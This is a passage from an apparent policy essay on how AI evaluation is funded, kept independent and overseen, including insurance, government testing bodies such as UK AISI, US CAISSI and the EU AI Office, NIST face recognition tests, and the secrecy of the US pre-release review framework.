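Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of insured harm, so its insurer expects to pay $10 million a year in claims. The insurer pays $1 million for an evaluation that finds a fault, and fixing the fault halves the risk. The insurer's expected cost falls to $6 million, including the evaluation. A competing insurer could skip the evaluation and also charge $6 million, but it would lose $4 million a year on average.

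Those losses could take a long time to appear. With a 2 per cent yearly risk, the careless insurer has an 82 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a claim. Managers could collect bonuses for years before a claim showed that the policy was priced too low. A regulator would therefore have to make insurers hold enough capital to pay a large claim, and check how they estimate risks when there is little data.

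Insurance is weakest for the disasters that most worry supporters of frontier audits. Suppose a model could cause $100 billion of harm, but the insurance policy pays at most $1 billion. Suppose also that a $2 million test would cut the yearly chance of disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The test would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it. A law could require cover for the full $100 billion, but few if any insurers could offer it. Insurers are already seeking to exclude some AI risks from their policies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to settle those requests quickly.

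Like liability, insurance gives nobody a reason to measure harm that never leads to a claim. An insurer also has little reason to publish what it learns, because a good risk assessment gives it an advantage over other insurers. Mandatory insurance could make some products safer without giving governments much new information.

Governments could combine insurance with a compulsory levy to pay for tests of harms that insurers ignore. A clearinghouse could assign the evaluators and publish their findings. The evaluators would still need a legal right of access, since a developer can obstruct an assigned evaluator as easily as one it hired.

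### Which ties each remedy removes

The table shows the effect of each remedy if a government or the industry adopts it without the others. "Reduced" means the tie gives the developer less influence over the evaluator.

| Remedy | Developer chooses the evaluator | Evaluator depends on its fees | Other business with the developer | Staff and donor ties | Developer controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
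| AEF-1 and the Forum's letter | Remains | Reduced | Removed, if developers comply | Partly disclosed | Reduced, if developers comply |
| Limit on revenue from one client | Remains | Reduced | Reduced only if the limit counts it | Remains | Remains |
| Assignment and payment by a clearinghouse | Removed | Removed for developers that take part | Remains unless banned | Reduced if conflicts disqualify auditors | Remains |
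| Compulsory levy | Remains unless the fund chooses | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Licensed IVOs that developers hire | Remains, within the licensed group | Remains | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence | Reduced if missing evidence prevents a pass |
| Mandatory insurance | Reduced, because the insurer can choose | Reduced | Remains | Remains | Reduced, because the insurer can refuse cover |

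## Government measurement and the cost of contracting it out

Clearinghouses, levies and licences all depend on someone in government who can recognise a poor evaluation. A licensing agency can't punish a lenient verifier if none of its own staff can tell that the tests were too easy.

### How a buyer loses the skill to judge

In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington of University College London argue that governments lose skills when they hand work to consultancies. People learn much of a technical job by doing it. When a government contracts the job out, the contractor's staff gain that experience, while the government's own staff learn mainly to manage contracts. Eventually the government may need a consultant to write the next contract, and may be unable to tell whether the work it receives is any good.

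Suppose a ministry employs 20 people who have run AI tests, then contracts out all testing. If a fifth of its staff leave each year and the replacements only manage contracts, about ten of the original 20 remain after three years. Fewer than seven remain after five years, and their testing experience is limited to models from before the contracting began.

Whittlestone and Clark gave a similar reason for building measurement inside government. They expected it to train officials who could analyse new technology, advise other departments and make the government less dependent on outsiders.

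The evidence for the general argument is suggestive. In *The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency*, Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) examined 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that those spending more on consultants tended to be less efficient. But the study did not measure whether hospital managers had lost skills. Causation could also run the other way, since an organisation that already lacks skills has more reason to hire consultants.

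Doing the work in-house doesn't guarantee competence either. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exam regulator, designed an algorithm to set grades in place of cancelled exams. It set about 39 per cent of A-level grades lower than teachers had recommended, and the government dropped it within days.

An evaluation is also harder to judge than some other services, because the buyer is paying for information it does not have. A city council can see whether a contractor has collected the rubbish without being able to do the job itself. But if a model solves 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, the model may be weak, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* warns that without good "capability elicitation", which means drawing out a model's full abilities, evaluators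 can seriously misjudge what it can do. An official who has never tried this would struggle to tell which explanation is right.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers for things like missing appointments. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model for part of the work, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

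The department could have caught these errors with little effort. The original report listed 141 sources and the corrected one listed 127. If the 14 missing sources were all false, an official who looked up ten of the original sources at random would have had about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one false source.

Other errors would have been much harder to find. Deloitte reported defects in the system and poor records of how its automated rules followed from the law. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. To check whether Deloitte had missed any defects, officials would have had to compare the software with the legislation themselves, the work they had hired Deloitte to do.

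The case supports the premise that people who rely on results cannot see the gaps in them, but only for some kinds of gap. Rudge spotted the false sources because the report was public and he knew the field. The report credited a colleague of his with a book she had not written. A defect that Deloitte never looked for would have left no such clue. If the department had not published the report, even the false sources might have gone unnoticed.

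### NIST's face recognition tests

The American standards institute NIST has tested face recognition since 2000, an exception to the premise that governments do not measure AI themselves. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers using photographs the developers have not seen. Many of the photographs come from visa applications, border crossings and police records.

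For a 2019 report on demographic differences, NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. Many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, so the problem was avoidable. Whittlestone and Clark add that Gender Shades, the independent study of face-analysis products, had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method.

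NIST has kept testing since then. In 2020 it found that face masks raised the error rates of even the best existing algorithms to about 5 per cent, and that some otherwise competent ones failed 20 to 50 per cent of the time. In 2023 it split the programme in two, one for recognising people and one for analysing faces. Under the second, it published tests of age-estimation software in 2024, when several governments were considering online age checks. NIST also updates its demographic results as developers submit new versions, which is close to the continuous monitoring described in the 2021 proposal.

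Participation is voluntary, and Amazon, which sold face recognition to police, did not submit its software for the 2019 report. The laboratory tests also cannot show how people use a match, including how much weight police officers give it. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after face recognition software picked out his old driving-licence photograph.

Face recognition suits public testing unusually well. The government already held millions of suitable photographs, and whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer. Federal agencies also buy the technology, so they had their own reason to want accurate results. NIST's newer AI Technology Evaluation also uses data that developers have not seen. But questions such as whether a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated have no set of correct answers to test against, and no government agency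 holds the data needed to answer them.

### Public AI evaluators in late 2026

Governments now have several bodies that test advanced AI models or help others test them. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

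| Body | Money or staff | Access to models | Publication | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About $80 million a year and over 100 technical staff | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Research, tools and some test results | Research grants and partnerships |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Voluntary | Guidance and tests of Chinese models | Agreements with Scale AI and OpenMined |
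| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025, many of them not testers | Legal powers since August 2026 | No general duty to publish evaluations | A tender of about €9 million for technical help |
| International measurement network | No testing laboratory of its own | Depends on its members | Guidance and results of joint tests | Writes guidance for private evaluators |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan. A bill that a House committee advanced in June would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer says the bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, still far below the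 British level.

AISI seems to get more from its voluntary access than the American centre does. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Transformer notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on recent models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, but readers can check its claim against the developers' documents.

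The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine developers that refuse access. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December 2026 these powers were only four months old, so there was little evidence yet of how well compulsory access works.

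The premise that governments lack measurement is therefore too strong as first stated. Governments do measure frontier models, but three of the four bodies in the table rely on developers' consent. Public bodies also have narrow agendas. When the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's announcement said the institute would not focus on bias, and a public evaluator that doesn't study hiring is of little help to rejected job applicants, even if it is independent.

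The international network's first guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade, because the network expects new evaluators to start with automated tests, which are easy to run at scale. The network has no commercial interest in that choice. The guidance leaves out how to build new tests, how to test AI agents and how to measure whether a model helps a person do harm. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever machines can easily score.

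### Britain's plan for a private market

The British government also wants private firms to do more of the checking. In September 2025 its technology department published a *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, in which "assurance" means checking AI systems and telling others how far to trust them. The department had earlier counted 524 British firms selling assurance. The roadmap listed poor quality control, a shortage of skills, limited access to information and a lack of innovation as the main obstacles to the industry's growth.

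The government planned to bring together professional bodies and other interested organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, followed by a framework of the skills assessors need. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund. It considered certifying or accrediting assurance firms, but thought this too early because methods and standards were still immature.

That caution is reasonable, since an official badge on an unreliable test could mislead buyers. But in the meantime, a voluntary code lets the client choose and pay the assessor. Private assurance may also grow fastest in areas where AISI does little testing. If a private firm clears a council's benefits software of bias, AISI can't easily tell whether the firm's method was sound. Other public bodies have some of the necessary skill. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, audited several makers of AI recruitment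 tools and published almost 300 recommendations in 2024. Whether public expertise keeps up with the growing private market will depend on such regulators continuing to test.

### The case against public measurement

Governments usually pay technical staff much less than AI companies do. The US Tech Force, a programme to recruit technical specialists for government, had hired only ten people by late May 2026, about six months after its launch, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Britain's experience suggests that governments can recruit despite low pay. UK AISI attracts staff with computing resources, early access to models and a structure meant to work like a start-up.

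Some of these staff come from the companies AISI tests, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A civil servant who hopes to return to her old employer has much the same conflict of interest as an assessor at a private evaluator. AISI also describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with both.

Government measurement can also be slow. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the American centre and the data company Scale AI announced their partnership in February 2025 and released their first benchmark 20 months later. Developers released several generations of models in that time.

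Political pressure has been the most visible problem in the United States. In April 2026, according to Transformer, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. ABC News found that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

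In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House that month asking it to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, later complained that the centre had also stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's work includes new draft guidance and an assessment of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, so ABC News was too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

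The recent assessments of named models on that list are all of Chinese models, so Americans can read their government's recent tests of those models but not of the American models most of them use. This favours American developers over their Chinese competitors, even though no American developer pays the centre. Public funding alone therefore does not protect outsiders' access to information.

Computer Weekly reports that Britain's institute will also move closer to its head of government, becoming part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. But it was still publishing test findings in late October 2026, including that a safeguard for biological models was effective but not necessarily durable. A protected right to publish may matter more than how close an institute is to political leaders.

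Even a well-run public institute can't stop a release without legal power. Westminster Brief reports that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach.

### The unpublished American framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The final order also forbids agencies from requiring licences. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are advanced enough to be covered.

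Officials finished the framework for these voluntary reviews on time in August, but did not publish it. Semafor reported that they planned to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, is suing to obtain the text. Its *Complaint* (2026) notes that the framework is not classified, and quotes an official's reply that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

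The government soon handed over 132 pages of almost entirely redacted records (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). It later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories accept that some parts may need to stay secret, but argue that the public should know the framework's standards and structure, and that Congress needs the text to write good laws. They also warn that sharing it only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory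 capture.

Small developers have a particular reason to object. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework appears to cover only closed models, so many open-source developers may not need a review, but they can't confirm this without reading the framework.

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them. That reason doesn't apply to the framework's rules, which the companies under review have already received, so keeping the rules secret mainly affects everyone else. Readers of the 132 pages can't tell which risks the government tests for, while METR's redacted report on Anthropic at least showed what kind of evidence was missing.

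Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the tests influence decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos worldwide within 90 minutes. The American centre appears to have tested at least one of the models days earlier, but Transformer reports that the test results seem to have had little influence compared with arguments among senior officials and business leaders.

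*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) mainly criticises the NSA's role in both setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it, because nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These nonprofit centres work under long-term government contracts and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on government agencies, and might hesitate to tell an important sponsor that its threshold is wrong.

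### Three ways to divide the work

A government can run tests itself, pay others to run tests on questions it chooses, or only license private evaluators. Under each arrangement, some things need to stay under public control.

| Arrangement | Example | Main weakness | What must stay public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All testing in-house | NIST's face recognition tests | Too few staff to cover every use of AI | Test data, skilled staff and a protected right to publish |
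| Government sets questions, others run tests | The Scale AI benchmark | The contractor may learn more than the government | Choice of questions, copies of data and code, and staff who repeat some tests |
| Government only licenses | California's designated verifiers | Officials may not recognise lenient tests | Required outcomes, incident data, the power to revoke licences and some testing staff |

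In-house testing does the most to build expertise within government, but it can't cover every AI system. METR's autumn assessment of one question at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work. An institute with 100 technical staff could do about 200 studies of that size a year if it did nothing else. That might be enough for the main frontier models, but not for the thousands of products that companies build on them.

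Scale AI's DualChem benchmark shows how the second arrangement can work. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's experts wrote 600 questions on knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale then tested about 30 models. On average, they answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Under this kind of research agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot pay its partner. Scale therefore earned no government fee for the benchmark, but Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in the company in 2025, so Scale has a reason to want Meta's models to do well.

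Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, said the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also offered to build similar tests in any field the government cares about. If officials accepted that offer for every field, they could end up choosing among tests they no longer knew how to design. They could at least rerun a test without Scale if they kept the questions and grading code.

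Repeating a sample of the work would help too. If a government contracts out 20 evaluations a year, two of which are seriously wrong, and its own staff repeat four chosen at random, they have about a 37 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the bad ones. That would miss many errors, but contractors would know that their work might be repeated, as the auditors in Gujarat did. The government's staff would also keep the skill to judge tests, because they would still be running them.

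Licensing verifiers requires the fewest government testers, but their job is the hardest. They have to judge whether a verifier's methods will catch faults in models that don't exist yet, while an official checking a contractor's result can rerun the same test. A government that chose licensing because it lacked technical staff would therefore still have to hire some, or let the verifiers judge one another.
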